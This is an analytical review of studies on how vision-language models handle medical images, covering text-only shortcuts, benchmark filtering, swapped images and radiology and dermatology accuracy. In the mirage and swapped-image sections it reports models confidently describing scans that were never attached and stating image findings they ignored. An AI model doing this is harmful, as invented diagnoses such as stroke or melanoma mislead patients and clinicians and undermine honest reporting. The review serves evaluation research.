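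The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model does without images. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images in two ways. In one, which they call mirage mode, they referred to the image as though it were there. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. GPT-5.1 usually did better in mirage mode. On MMMU-Pro, a general benchmark of college-level questions, it did better in mirage mode in 23 subjects and worse in five, with two ties.

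Asadi and colleagues suggest that when the model assumes an image exists, it draws on patterns it doesn't use when guessing openly. They acknowledge that they inferred this without examining the model's inner workings. The sentence about the missing image may simply make the model more cautious or change how it weighs the options. Either way, researchers who tell a model that the image is missing may underestimate how much the text reveals about the answer. Pokrywka and colleagues deliberately didn't tell their models, but Hirano and colleagues did, so the Japanese text-only scores may be too low.

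### The mirage score and the part that is luck

Asadi and colleagues summarize each result in a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

On six benchmarks, three of them medical, four models from 2025 kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks toward the top.

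The score doesn't allow for guessing. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 877 correctly without images, or 43.9%. It scored 65.5% with them, so its mirage score is 43.9 / 65.5 = 0.67. But a model that knew nothing would be right 20% of the time. Subtracting this from both figures gives

(43.9 − 20) / (65.5 − 20) = 0.52.

GPT-5.1 therefore kept about half of its above-chance accuracy without the images, compared with two-thirds of its total accuracy. Asadi and colleagues don't make this correction. The table shows the corrected figures for the three models for which they give counts.

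| Model on MedXpertQA-MM | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Score after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three with images and the least accurate without them. Its figures also conflict with the paper's prominent claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the amount the images added. On this benchmark, images raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 39.9 points, from 37.9%. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, they raised it by 36.7 points, from 32.1%. The percentages behind the claim may come from separate runs, but the claim is at least doubtful for this model.

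Luck matters even more in VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark in the set, because all 430 of the questions Asadi and colleagues used are yes/no. Random guessing scores 50%, so a model that gets 75% with images would have a mirage score of 0.67 even if it only guessed without them. The claim about every pairing is also uninformative here, because a model that scores at least 50% without images can gain at most 50 points from them.

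The same correction changes the Microsoft results. Without the images, GPT-5 kept 78% of its above-chance accuracy on the NEJM questions and 38% on those that required an image. It kept 94% on the JAMA questions, which usually have four options.

A fixed rate of chance is also sometimes the wrong baseline. *ModaLens* (2026) includes 3,199 test questions about chest X-rays, and the answer to 84.6% of them is "yes". A model that received neither the X-ray nor the radiologist's report scored 84.6%, the same as always answering yes. When the researchers gave "yes" and "no" cases equal weight, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Given the X-ray but no report, it scored 77.3%, worse than always answering yes. When it had the report, removing the X-ray lowered its score by only 1.8 points.

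### Filtering out the easy questions

If some questions give themselves away, a natural remedy is to delete them. Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing a group of models:

1. Ask every model all the questions without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Test the models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It deleted 1,486 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM, or 74%. Much of that is luck, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of the benchmark doesn't need images. The chance that three independent random guessers all miss a five-option question is 0.8³ = 0.512, so B-Clean would delete 49% of the benchmark even if none of the models knew anything. With ten random guessers, it would delete 89%. This calculation isn't in the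 paper, though Asadi and colleagues warn that the high removal rates don't necessarily reflect poor questions.

The actual figure is still well above 49%, so the text helps. The models also tended to get the same questions right. At the accuracies in the table, B-Clean would have deleted 82% of the questions if the models' successes had been independent. The overlap suggests that all three models can get some answers from the text alone.

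Accuracy fell sharply on the remaining questions. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 fell from 65.5% to 41.1% and Gemini 3 Pro from 77.8% to 52.3%. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter itself can cause such drops. It deletes every question whose text led a model to the right answer and keeps those whose text led to a wrong one, so a model that gives any weight to the text will do badly on the questions that remain.

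Some of the weight given to patient history is legitimate. A doctor who sees a shadow on a lung should suspect cancer sooner in a 70-year-old smoker than in a 20-year-old. B-Clean removes many cases in which the history suggests the correct diagnosis, so the remaining cases overrepresent unusual patients. It is better suited to ranking models than to estimating how well they read images, and Asadi and colleagues likewise say that the filtered scores aren't absolute measures.

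Its effect on rankings was limited. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, where they had been almost level, GPT-5.1 moved ahead by 2 points, or about ten questions. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from 8 points ahead to 1 point behind. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three.

Wang and colleagues built their own filtered set of 1,000 questions by repairing some flawed questions and deleting others. Without images, models scored 5.2% on it, again far below chance. The researchers call the set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than shortcut-free, which is sensible because a future model may use cues that current models don't.

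### Swapping in the wrong image

Changing the image is a better test of whether a model uses it than removing it. If the change should alter the answer but the model gives the same one, the model either ignored the new image or misread it.

Gu and colleagues chose 40 NEJM questions in which the correct answer depends closely on the image. They replaced each image with one from the internet that fit a wrong option, which made that option correct, and left the text unchanged. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.8% to 47.5%.

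The researchers take the drop as a sign that the models rely on learned associations between images and answers instead of interpreting what they see. But the scores also show that GPT-5 was using the images. If it had repeated its original answers, it could have been right only in the cases it first got wrong, which were 16.7% of the total. So in at least 35% of the trials, it changed its answer to the one that fit the new image.

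GPT-5 also made some mistakes in response to the image. One question had an image of a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends down into the spinal canal. When Gu and colleagues replaced it with a picture of a brain aneurysm, GPT-5 and four other models answered Paget disease, a bone disorder. That answer was wrong for both images, so GPT-5 had evidently responded to the new picture but misread it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder, and 40 questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

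Zafar and colleagues randomly swapped images within each of four benchmarks and also tried gray images. They tested a small general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and two versions that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning, one on medical text alone. On 100 questions about tissue slides, the text-trained version scored 56% with the right slides and 65% with the wrong ones. The wrong slides probably didn't help, since the margin of error is wide enough to include no difference or a modest benefit from the right ones.

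Between 68% and 74% of the models' responses contained a specific claim about the image, such as the location or shape of an abnormality. In 38% to 43% of all responses, the model included such a claim but gave the same final answer when the researchers swapped the image. In one example, the researchers asked the text-trained version whether the liver was normal, but gave it a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal CT scan. Its response stated that a chest X-ray gives a poor view of the liver, but still called the liver normal.

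An unchanged answer is sometimes correct. If a question is yes/no and the two answers are equally common, a randomly chosen replacement image calls for the same answer half the time, so a perfect reader would change its answer after only 50% of swaps. The untrained model changed 43% of its answers on VQA-RAD, which is not far below that 50%. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only new images that required a different answer, but they had to find every image by hand.

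### Describing images that aren't there

If a hospital's software fails to attach a scan, or attaches the wrong one, a model should point out the error. Asadi and colleagues tested this by asking models 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to birds, without sending any images. On average, the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. They call these descriptions mirages.

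For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on the left side of the brain from an MRI that didn't exist. When asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with convincing details. Adding an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, which is common in evaluations, raised the rate of mirages to between 90% and 100% of the questions for most models.

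GPT-5 graded the responses and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The researchers sent the questions through APIs. In the ordinary chat apps, the models pointed out missing images more often, until the researchers added a line saying there was one attachment.

The invented findings leaned toward disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a tissue slide, 200 times for each, using the same false line about an attachment. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, so a patient whose photograph failed to upload could be wrongly told they have a serious illness. People rarely ask for a diagnosis of an ordinary mole,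 so the model's guess may reflect what such questions are usually about.

Offering a model "Unknown" as an answer doesn't always lead it to abstain. Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on image-required questions without the images, and its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9% when they replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". The change mainly left the model with one fewer disease to consider.

A simple software check can detect that a scan is missing, but not that the attached scan belongs to another patient. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tested 14 vision-language models with blank and unrelated images and found mirage rates of 57% to 75% under a basic prompt. Neither experiment included the models of autumn 2026.

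Training can reduce the problem. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Ahmed, Miah and colleagues paired each training question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The models learned to answer when the image was correct and decline otherwise. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of blank or wrong images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Training eliminated mirages from blank images, and most of the remaining ones came from wrong images of the same kind, the most likely mix-up in a radiology department. Training also made the models refuse some valid images, at rates ranging from 3.5% to 25% across four runs with the same model.

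## Experiments that compare text, image and both

To learn what an image contributes, researchers need a model's score from the text alone, its score from the image alone, and its answers when the two disagree. In such experiments, an image helps most when the text contains little information, and models usually follow the text when it conflicts with the image, even when the text is wrong.

### What an image adds to a written case

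*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4V Turbo, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, on 945 questions from the NEJM Image Challenge. Each question has an image and five answer options, and the text ranges from "What is the diagnosis?" to a detailed history. The model answered 63% correctly with both the image and the text, 48% with only the text and 37% with only the image. People who took the quiz averaged 49%, and guessing would score 20%.

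The researchers then sorted the questions into ten groups by word count:

- On the shortest questions, the model often refused to answer without the image. With both inputs it did no better than with the image alone, and worse than people.
- On questions of medium length, it did better with both inputs than with either one.
- On the longest questions, it did equally well with and without the image, and much better than with the image alone.

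The image therefore made a large difference when the text was uninformative and none when the text was detailed. The average gain of 15 points also includes some questions that the model refused to answer from the text alone. Buckley and colleagues counted these refusals as wrong, although a random guess would have been right a fifth of the time.

One question showed a rash under ultraviolet light. GPT-4V answered erythrasma, a bacterial skin infection that glows coral red under this light. It gave the same answer without the image because the text mentioned the light. But it failed to recognize a sunken breastbone that 79% of people identified.

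Buckley and colleagues report that the models' accuracy rose with the length of the text, while people's did not. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody answered the same question with and without its text. If the quiz's editors write longer histories for harder images, the text could help people without raising their scores on questions with longer text.

Newer questions have more text, so a model's score also depends on which years a study covers. Another group had reported 88.7% for GPT-4 on the 348 most recent questions. Memorization probably doesn't explain the higher score, since the model did at least as well on questions published after its training data ended.

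Buckley and colleagues also tested GPT-4V on 69 of the long NEJM conferences. One physician graded the lists of diagnoses, and adding the images either made no difference to performance or lowered it. The text of such cases usually describes the important scans, as with the "comb sign" on the bowel CT, so an image can add only what the description left out.

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, puts image cases into a simulated consultation. A model plays the doctor, questions a simulated patient for up to 20 turns and must name the diagnosis without a list of options. For 120 NEJM cases, the researchers either supplied the image at the start or made the model request it.

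| Model | Image supplied at the start | Image on request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4 | 27.7% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.0% | 6.1% |

All four models scored about two points lower when they had to ask for the image, a small difference of two to three cases out of 120. Schmidgall and colleagues did not run these cases without the image, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the image helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.1% on the benchmark's text-only consultations, but those came from licensing-exam questions, which are probably easier. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

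### When the text points to another disease

Buckley and colleagues added misleading text to the 348 questions that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone. When a fictional colleague suggested a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's suggestion 68% of the time. When they instead added an invented patient history that fit a wrong option, accuracy fell to 6.8%.

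The starting figure of 100% overstates what the model could do, because the researchers selected questions it had already got right, and some of those answers were lucky. If the model either recognized an image or guessed blindly among five options, its 37% score would consist of about 21% recognized and 16% guessed correctly. On a second attempt without misleading text, it would then get about 66% of the 348 selected questions right. A drop from 66% to 27% would still be large, and 6.8% is far below the 20% expected from guessing.

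Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found the same tendency in newer models. They used 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal and half with exactly one of five findings, such as fluid around the lungs. The models classified each case as normal or abnormal, so guessing would score 50%. To create a conflict between image and text, the researchers kept the X-ray and replaced its text with that of a patient with the opposite label. The table gives percentages for four of the eight models.

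| Model | Both inputs | Text only | Image only | Agreed with the X-ray when the text conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 83 | 67 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 83 | 68 | 17 |
| Qwen2-VL | 81 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78 | 78 | 50 | 20 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro got some information from the X-rays, since they did better than chance with the image alone. But adding the X-ray to the text did not make them more accurate. MedGemma was more accurate with the text alone (81%) than with both (76%).

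The researchers also made the reverse swap, keeping the text and replacing the X-ray. GPT-5's accuracy only fell from 83% to 82%, and they conclude that changing the text lowers accuracy far more than changing the image. But they scored these answers against the original label, which still matched the text. GPT-5 agreed with the X-ray 18% of the time after the first swap and with the text 82% of the time after the second. These are the same result, because both swaps pair an X-ray with text from a patient with the opposite label.

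The conflicting text must have overturned at least 78% of GPT-5's correct answers, because accuracy fell from 83% to 18%. Restrepo and colleagues also understate this effect in one place, where they report the figure as 62%.

It is unclear what the text contained, because the paper calls it a radiology report in some places and the clinical indication or history in others. The answer key comes from CheXpert labels, which a program extracts from the report. If the models also received the report, text had the same unfair advantage as in Shahid and Iqbal's experiment. The text-only score of 83% doesn't show which text the models received, because it seems low for GPT-5 reading a full report and high for a model given only the reason for the examination.

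Following the text can be sensible for a weak reader of images. Suppose that GPT-5 is right 83% of the time from text and 67% from the X-ray, and that the two kinds of error are independent. Then

- only the text-based answer is right in 0.83 × 0.33 = 27% of cases;
- only the image-based answer is right in 0.67 × 0.17 = 11% of cases.

When the two answers differ, the text-based one is right about 70% of the time. Relying on the text fails when it is wrong or belongs to another patient, which is when a hospital most needs a second reader. If real mistakes affected GPT-5 the way the swapped texts did, it would correct fewer than one wrong report in five. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

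The leading models were much better at disregarding text about other examinations. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented earlier reports for each patient. Four concerned other parts of the body, such as the knee, and one described an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one. With all five, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%, while MedGemma 1.5's fell from 85% to 71%.

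### Doctors also rely on the text

Written context often helps human readers too. One quiz question showed skin lesions on a recent immigrant from Pakistan. From the image alone, GPT-4V answered scrofula, a form of tuberculosis. Given the text as well, it took into account how common leprosy is in Pakistan and answered correctly. A dermatologist would be right to use the same information.

Context can mislead doctors too. Buckley and colleagues cite a patient with tethered cord syndrome, in which surrounding tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. Physicians repeatedly missed the signs on the patient's MRI because they relied on a written interpretation.

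This is a good reply to anyone who expects a competent reader to ignore the text. It is a weaker defense of the models, because neither research team gave doctors the same misleading text, so the experiments can't show whether models are easier to mislead than doctors. A radiologist who saw clear lungs and a report of a large fluid collection would probably suspect a mix-up, whereas GPT-4V rarely recognized the discrepancy.

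AgentClinic found much smaller effects from adding bias to text-only consultations. For example, its researchers instructed the simulated patient to distrust the doctor, or the model playing the doctor to dwell on a recent case. GPT-4's accuracy fell by at most four percentage points, from 52% to 48%. But GPT-4 could ask further questions and sometimes refused to act out the bias, so this was a milder test than showing it a colleague's confident wrong answer.

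A model that receives the report before interpreting the scan is a poor check on the report's author, even if models and doctors are equally suggestible. Buckley and colleagues warn that such a system may amplify human biases. A hospital could reduce this risk by having the model interpret the scan before it receives the report, then prompting it to explain any disagreement.

### The same findings in pixels and in words

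To separate misreading from bad reasoning, researchers can give a model the same case twice, once as the raw image and once as an expert's written findings. Comparing the two answers suggests the cause of an error, although any of the four combinations of right and wrong answers can occur by luck.

| Answer from written findings | Answer from the image | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model can read the image and reason from it |
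| Right | Wrong | The model misread the image |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the necessary knowledge or reasoning, and may also have misread the image |
| Wrong | Right | The description omitted something visible |

Because the expert has already picked out the abnormality, the difference between the two scores includes the work of searching the scan.

*Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* describes an early experiment on brain MRI by Schramm and colleagues. GPT-4V diagnosed 69% of cases correctly when it had the image, annotations, the medical history and a written description of the findings. The description contributed most to its accuracy, followed by the history, while the image alone gave poor results.

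*NPCBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger and more recent evidence. It covers nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose. Doctors assign it a T stage from 1 to 4 according to how far the tumor has grown into nearby structures. For 100 patients, experts recorded from MRI scans which of 18 structures the tumor had invaded.

The researchers then applied a fixed rule to these findings. Invasion of the cavernous sinus, a space beside the pituitary gland, meant T4. Otherwise, invasion of the skull base or certain other structures meant T3, invasion of particular muscles or the space beside the throat meant T2, and anything else meant T1. The rule gave the correct stage for 99 patients when applied to the experts' findings. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that accepts only text, also got 99 right from the same findings.

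The rule was right for only 36 patients when it used the findings that Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted from the MRI images. Answering T4 for everyone would have been right for 35. A single false alarm can cause an error. For example, if the model calls a healthy patch of skull base invaded, the rule stages a T1 tumor as T3.

In a third condition, the researchers supplied the correct name of each structure and used Gemini's judgment only on whether the tumor had invaded it. The rule was then right for 49 patients. Misidentified structures accounted for 13 points of the gap, and wrong judgments about invasion accounted for the other 50. Supplying the correct names didn't help with GPT-5.1's findings, for which the rule's accuracy was 34% with the names and 36% without them.

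This is clear evidence of a failure to read the images, but the task requires almost no reasoning once the findings are known. Most diagnoses require more than a checklist. In *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested harder reasoning with 207 radiology cases from the Eurorad library. The models received the patient's history and the written imaging findings, and chose the diagnosis from a list. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 91.8% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 89.4%.

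The scores suggest that these models can usually diagnose a case from a radiologist's findings, at least when the right answer is on a short list. Munim and colleagues chose cases released after the models' training data ended, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. But they did not give the models the scans, so the study covers only the text half of the comparison. Jung, Phillipi and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of large language models in generating differential diagnosis from clinical presentation*, used the same design for 164 pediatric radiology cases, with text descriptions and no images.

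Other evidence puts more of the blame on reasoning. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025) introduced Neural-MedBench, a test based on brain and nerve cases, and sorted the models' wrong answers by their main cause:

- 51% were reasoning failures, in which the model noted the important findings but drew the wrong conclusion;
- 27% were failures of perception;
- 13% rested on findings that the model had invented;
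- 9% came from missing medical knowledge.

Perception and invention together account for 40% of the errors, so image-related errors were common here too. This method is less reliable than giving the model both versions of a case, because it relies on the model's written answer to show what the model detected in the image. A model can mention a correct finding without detecting it, because the finding is typical of the disease it already rates as likely.

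The results are compatible, because tasks differ in how much of their difficulty lies in reading the images. Staging a tumor is easy once someone has read the MRI correctly, while a puzzling neurological case may remain difficult even after every finding is known.

Written reasoning seemed to do little to improve perception in the OctoMed experiments. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that general, medical and closed commercial models often did worse on medical image questions when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. The researchers argue that an early misreading of the image affects every later step. One of their remedies is to add an expert-level written description to the model's input, which should improve the answers but means that someone else has to interpret the image.

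### Correct findings and treatment decisions

NPCBench includes an experiment that tests whether misreading images changes a model's answers about patient care. It uses 146 questions about the treatment and follow-up of 25 patients. Fourteen models answered each question twice, first with their own findings on the tissue slide, the T stage and the invaded structures, and then with experts' findings instead. The researchers did not change the images or the rest of the clinical record.

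Correct findings made little difference to the average accuracy of the care answers, which changed by between −3.2 and +4.1 points, depending on the model. For 12 of the 14 models, the margin of error included no change. The two clear improvements were 3.4 points for Hulu-Med-32B, a medical model, and 4.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B.

One explanation is that the record already contained what the models needed. It included treatment history and, where relevant, the cancer's spread to lymph nodes and distant organs, and its overall stage. The overall stage depends partly on the T stage, so it could make up for a wrong T stage in the model's own findings. The experiment therefore shows only that these questions seldom depended on image findings once the rest of the record was available, not that image findings are irrelevant to treatment. With 25 patients, it could also have missed a modest benefit,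 and it didn't include the strongest commercial models.

The benchmark's main results show that a model can answer treatment questions well and still read images poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 195 of 217 care questions correctly (90%), but gave the right T stage for only 19 of 100 patients. For 72 patients, it answered every care question correctly despite an error in the T stage or the tissue diagnosis. If the benchmark had scored only the treatment decisions, the model would have looked almost ready to manage these patients.

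### When the text already contains the diagnosis

Comparing text with images is fair only if the text doesn't reveal the diagnosis. In *Multimodal Machine Learning Approach for Diagnosing Atopic Dermatitis*, Widiawaty, Indriatmi and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema, from four similar skin conditions. They started with 926 samples of atopic dermatitis and 697 of the other conditions. A classifier given only photographs reached about 90% accuracy on test images. One given only the clinical text reached 100%, and one given both reached 98.28%.

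Taken at face value, these figures mean that adding the photograph made the diagnosis slightly worse. In the paper's summary, the researchers describe the combined classifier as better than either input alone, which contradicts their own result for text. They split the data differently for the text and image classifiers, so the 1.7-point gap between text alone and both inputs may not reflect a real difference. The perfect score is a more important problem.

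The text came from a template with fields for age, symptoms, family history and so on. Two fields were for the major and minor diagnostic criteria of atopic dermatitis, and the researchers filled these in only for patients who had the disease. A classifier could therefore score 100% by checking only whether these two fields were filled in. Dermatologists had also used these criteria to make the diagnosis.

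Age was another shortcut. In the first phase of the study, 314 samples from children under 12 were of atopic dermatitis and only four were of the other conditions, so answering "atopic dermatitis" for every child in that group would have been right 99% of the time. Age is legitimate evidence because atopic dermatitis is more common in children, but children also get contact dermatitis and psoriasis. Age is therefore far more informative in this sample than it would be in a clinic.

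Widiawaty and colleagues acknowledge that near-perfect accuracy may be a sign of leakage, for example from keywords that appear only in atopic dermatitis cases. To test for this, they could retrain the text classifier without the two criteria fields and compare patients of similar ages. A fair text input would contain only what a doctor could have written before diagnosing the patient, like the stated reasons for examination in Shahid and Iqbal's X-ray experiment.

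## How models perform on radiology and dermatology cases

Vision-language models (VLMs) correctly answer most multiple-choice exam questions about scans and skin photographs. They do much worse on photographs of hospital patients and on complete scans, and radiologists still outscore them on hard cases. Most published scores are for models released in 2025. A few are for models from 2026, but none of the medical tests below includes a model released in October or November 2026.

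### Skin photographs from hospital patients

*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 5,811 dermatology consultations from one US institution between 2014 and 2023, with 46,405 photographs, about eight per case. The lighting and framing varied, and many photographs showed several lesions or a distracting background. The researchers compared these cases with three public collections of skin photographs: DermNet, Fitzpatrick17k and SCIN.

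Each model listed up to three diagnoses in free text. For a sample of 2,000 from each collection, a language model then judged whether the list included the correct diagnosis. Its judgments closely matched those of dermatologists on a subset. For the two best of the five models, both from 2025, the table gives the percentage of lists that included the correct diagnosis.

| Photographs and text | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma 4B |
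|---|---|---|
| DermNet | 42.3 | 26.6 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 32.4 | 20.0 |
| SCIN | 48.6 | 39.5 |
| Hospital, photographs only | 24.7 | 13.4 |
| Hospital, photographs and referring doctor's note | 38.9 | 28.8 |

The drop in scores depends on which public collection the hospital photographs are compared with. GPT-4.1's score on the hospital photographs was half its score on SCIN, but only 8 points below its score on Fitzpatrick17k. Severe diseases made up 44% of the hospital cases and less than 20% of each public collection, and the hospital cases included many drug reactions. Jiang and colleagues didn't match the diseases across the collections, so the drop reflects both messier photographs and harder diagnoses.

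The study has no score for dermatologists working from the same photographs, so GPT-4.1's 24.7% can't be compared with a specialist's result. The photographs may also be better than those a family doctor would send, because members of the dermatology team took some of them.

#### What the notes added

Adding the referring doctor's note improved every model's score, partly because many notes suggested a diagnosis. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.1% with photographs alone to 46.6% when the note suggested a diagnosis, and from 23.5% to 32.2% when the note only described the patient.

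Notes also turned some right answers into wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues write that adding context worsened performance in as many as 84% of cases, but their figures add up only if that percentage applies to cases the model had first got right. For GPT-4.1 and notes without a suggested diagnosis:

- the model was right in 23.5% of cases from the photographs, and the notes overturned 32.8% of those answers, or 7.7% of all cases;
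- it was wrong in the other 76.5%, and the notes corrected 21.5% of those, or 16.4% of all cases;
- 23.5 − 7.7 + 16.4 = 32.2%, which matches the reported accuracy.

The 84% figure is for SkinGPT-4, a dermatology model that was initially right in fewer than 2% of these cases, so the notes overturned a correct answer in about 1.6% of all cases. GPT-4.1's result is more worrying because it lost roughly one correct answer for every two it gained, although some answers might have changed on a second attempt even without the notes. The comparison also groups correct and incorrect suggestions together, so it gives little direct evidence of how a wrong suggestion affects a model. The experiments with invented histories and swapped X-ray text test that better.

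#### Triage by severity

A hospital might use a model to decide which patients a dermatologist should see first. Jiang and colleagues measured sensitivity, the share of severe cases in which the model named a severe disease. From photographs alone, sensitivity was 45.6% for MedGemma and 36.4% for GPT-4.1. With notes added, both reached roughly 55% to 65%, and LLaVA-Med, an older medical model, reached 65% to 72%. Sensitivity generally fell when the researchers removed cases with a suggested diagnosis.

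A model with 65% sensitivity would miss about 15 of the 44 severe cases among 100 such patients. Sensitivity also doesn't measure false alarms, so a model that named a severe disease for everyone would score 100%. LLaVA-Med was the most sensitive model even though it diagnosed only about 4% of cases correctly from photographs, so it may have named severe diseases often. Jiang and colleagues consider triage a more realistic use than diagnosis, but only if a person checks the results.

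Dermatologists also rated a sample of answers from the four openly available models. For hospital cases, they gave MedGemma's answers about 4.2 out of 5 for relevant visual detail when its diagnosis was right and 1.2 when it was wrong. Scores for factual accuracy differed much less. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these models fail mainly because they miss or misread skin features, not because they reason badly. This conclusion fits the evidence from MRI staging of throat cancer, but the ratings support it only weakly, because a reviewer who knows that a diagnosis is wrong may rate the details behind it as irrelevant, and the sample appears to include only about 30 answers per model in each setting.

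### Why dermatology scores higher on CPC-Bench

Dermatology was the models' best specialty on CPC-Bench, a benchmark that Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built from 7,102 NEJM conferences and the journal's image quiz. Their paper, *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, also introduces CaBot, which gives OpenAI's o3 two similar past cases and a search tool covering 1.6 million medical abstracts.

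CaBot scored 81% on the text tasks and 68% on the multimodal tasks, while o3 alone scored 76% and 67%. CaBot's 13-point gap does not isolate the effect of having to interpret images, because the two sets of tasks use different questions and also differ in difficulty and scoring. In the text tasks, the model lists diagnoses, plans tests, answers questions about a case and finds the source of a medical claim. In the multimodal tasks, it takes the image quiz, answers questions about published figures and diagnoses cases from their images and tables alone.

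Some of these scores have little to do with images. On the source-finding task, CaBot found the right article 54% of the time and o3 27%, because CaBot could search the literature. That ability probably explains much of CaBot's lead over o3 on text. To measure how much worse models do when they have to interpret images, researchers would need to test the same cases as text and as images, as in the tumor-staging experiment.

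Buckley, Conci and colleagues also sorted image questions by specialty. CaBot scored 79% in dermatology, 76% on tissue slides, 58% in cardiology, and 58% to 67% in radiology, depending on the task. The margins of error are wide, from 69% to 87% for dermatology and from 47% to 68% for cardiology.

Several differences could explain why CaBot scored 79% in dermatology and GPT-4.1 scored only 24.7% on the hospital photographs. They are different models, and CaBot chose from a list of answers, while GPT-4.1 had to produce the diagnosis itself. A journal picks photographs that show a condition clearly, and its quiz has been online for years, so some of the questions may have been in o3's training data. GPT-4.1 scored only 32% to 49% on public photographs without answer options, which suggests that much of the gap would remain even if the hospital photographs were as clear as the public ones.

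### Written and image questions in radiology exams

Two studies published in 2026 separate text-only radiology questions from those with images. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 298 questions in Chinese and English from professional exams, journal quizzes and teaching sites. They tested most of the models between mid-December 2025 and the end of January 2026, added Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in September, and published the paper in November 2026.

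*Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models* (Huang, Samvelian and colleagues, April 2026) tested models from the second half of 2025 on 106 questions from the 2022 in-training exam that US radiology residents take to check their progress. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the number of questions in parentheses.

| Model | Liu, written (100) | Liu, image (198) | Huang, written (42) | Huang, image (64) |
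|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 85.9 | 95.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.0 | 71.7 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | – | 90.5 | 60.9 |
| Copilot with GPT-5 | – | – | 88.1 | 51.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 92.9 | 46.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | – | – | 90.5 | 50.0 |
| Doubao | 87.0 | 74.7 | – | – |
| Yuanbao | 90.0 | 63.6 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.0 | 66.2 | – | – |

Every model did better on written questions than on questions with images, by an average of 18 points in the first study and 37 in the second. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap doesn't measure only difficulty with images. In the residents' exam, for example, seven of the 42 written questions were about physics, which a model can learn from textbooks.

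Gemini 3 Pro answered 86% of Liu and colleagues' radiology questions correctly, but scored 22 points lower on the residents' images. The 86% therefore doesn't describe its accuracy on radiology images in general. Many of Liu and colleagues' questions came from public quizzes and teaching sites, so they may have been in the models' training data.

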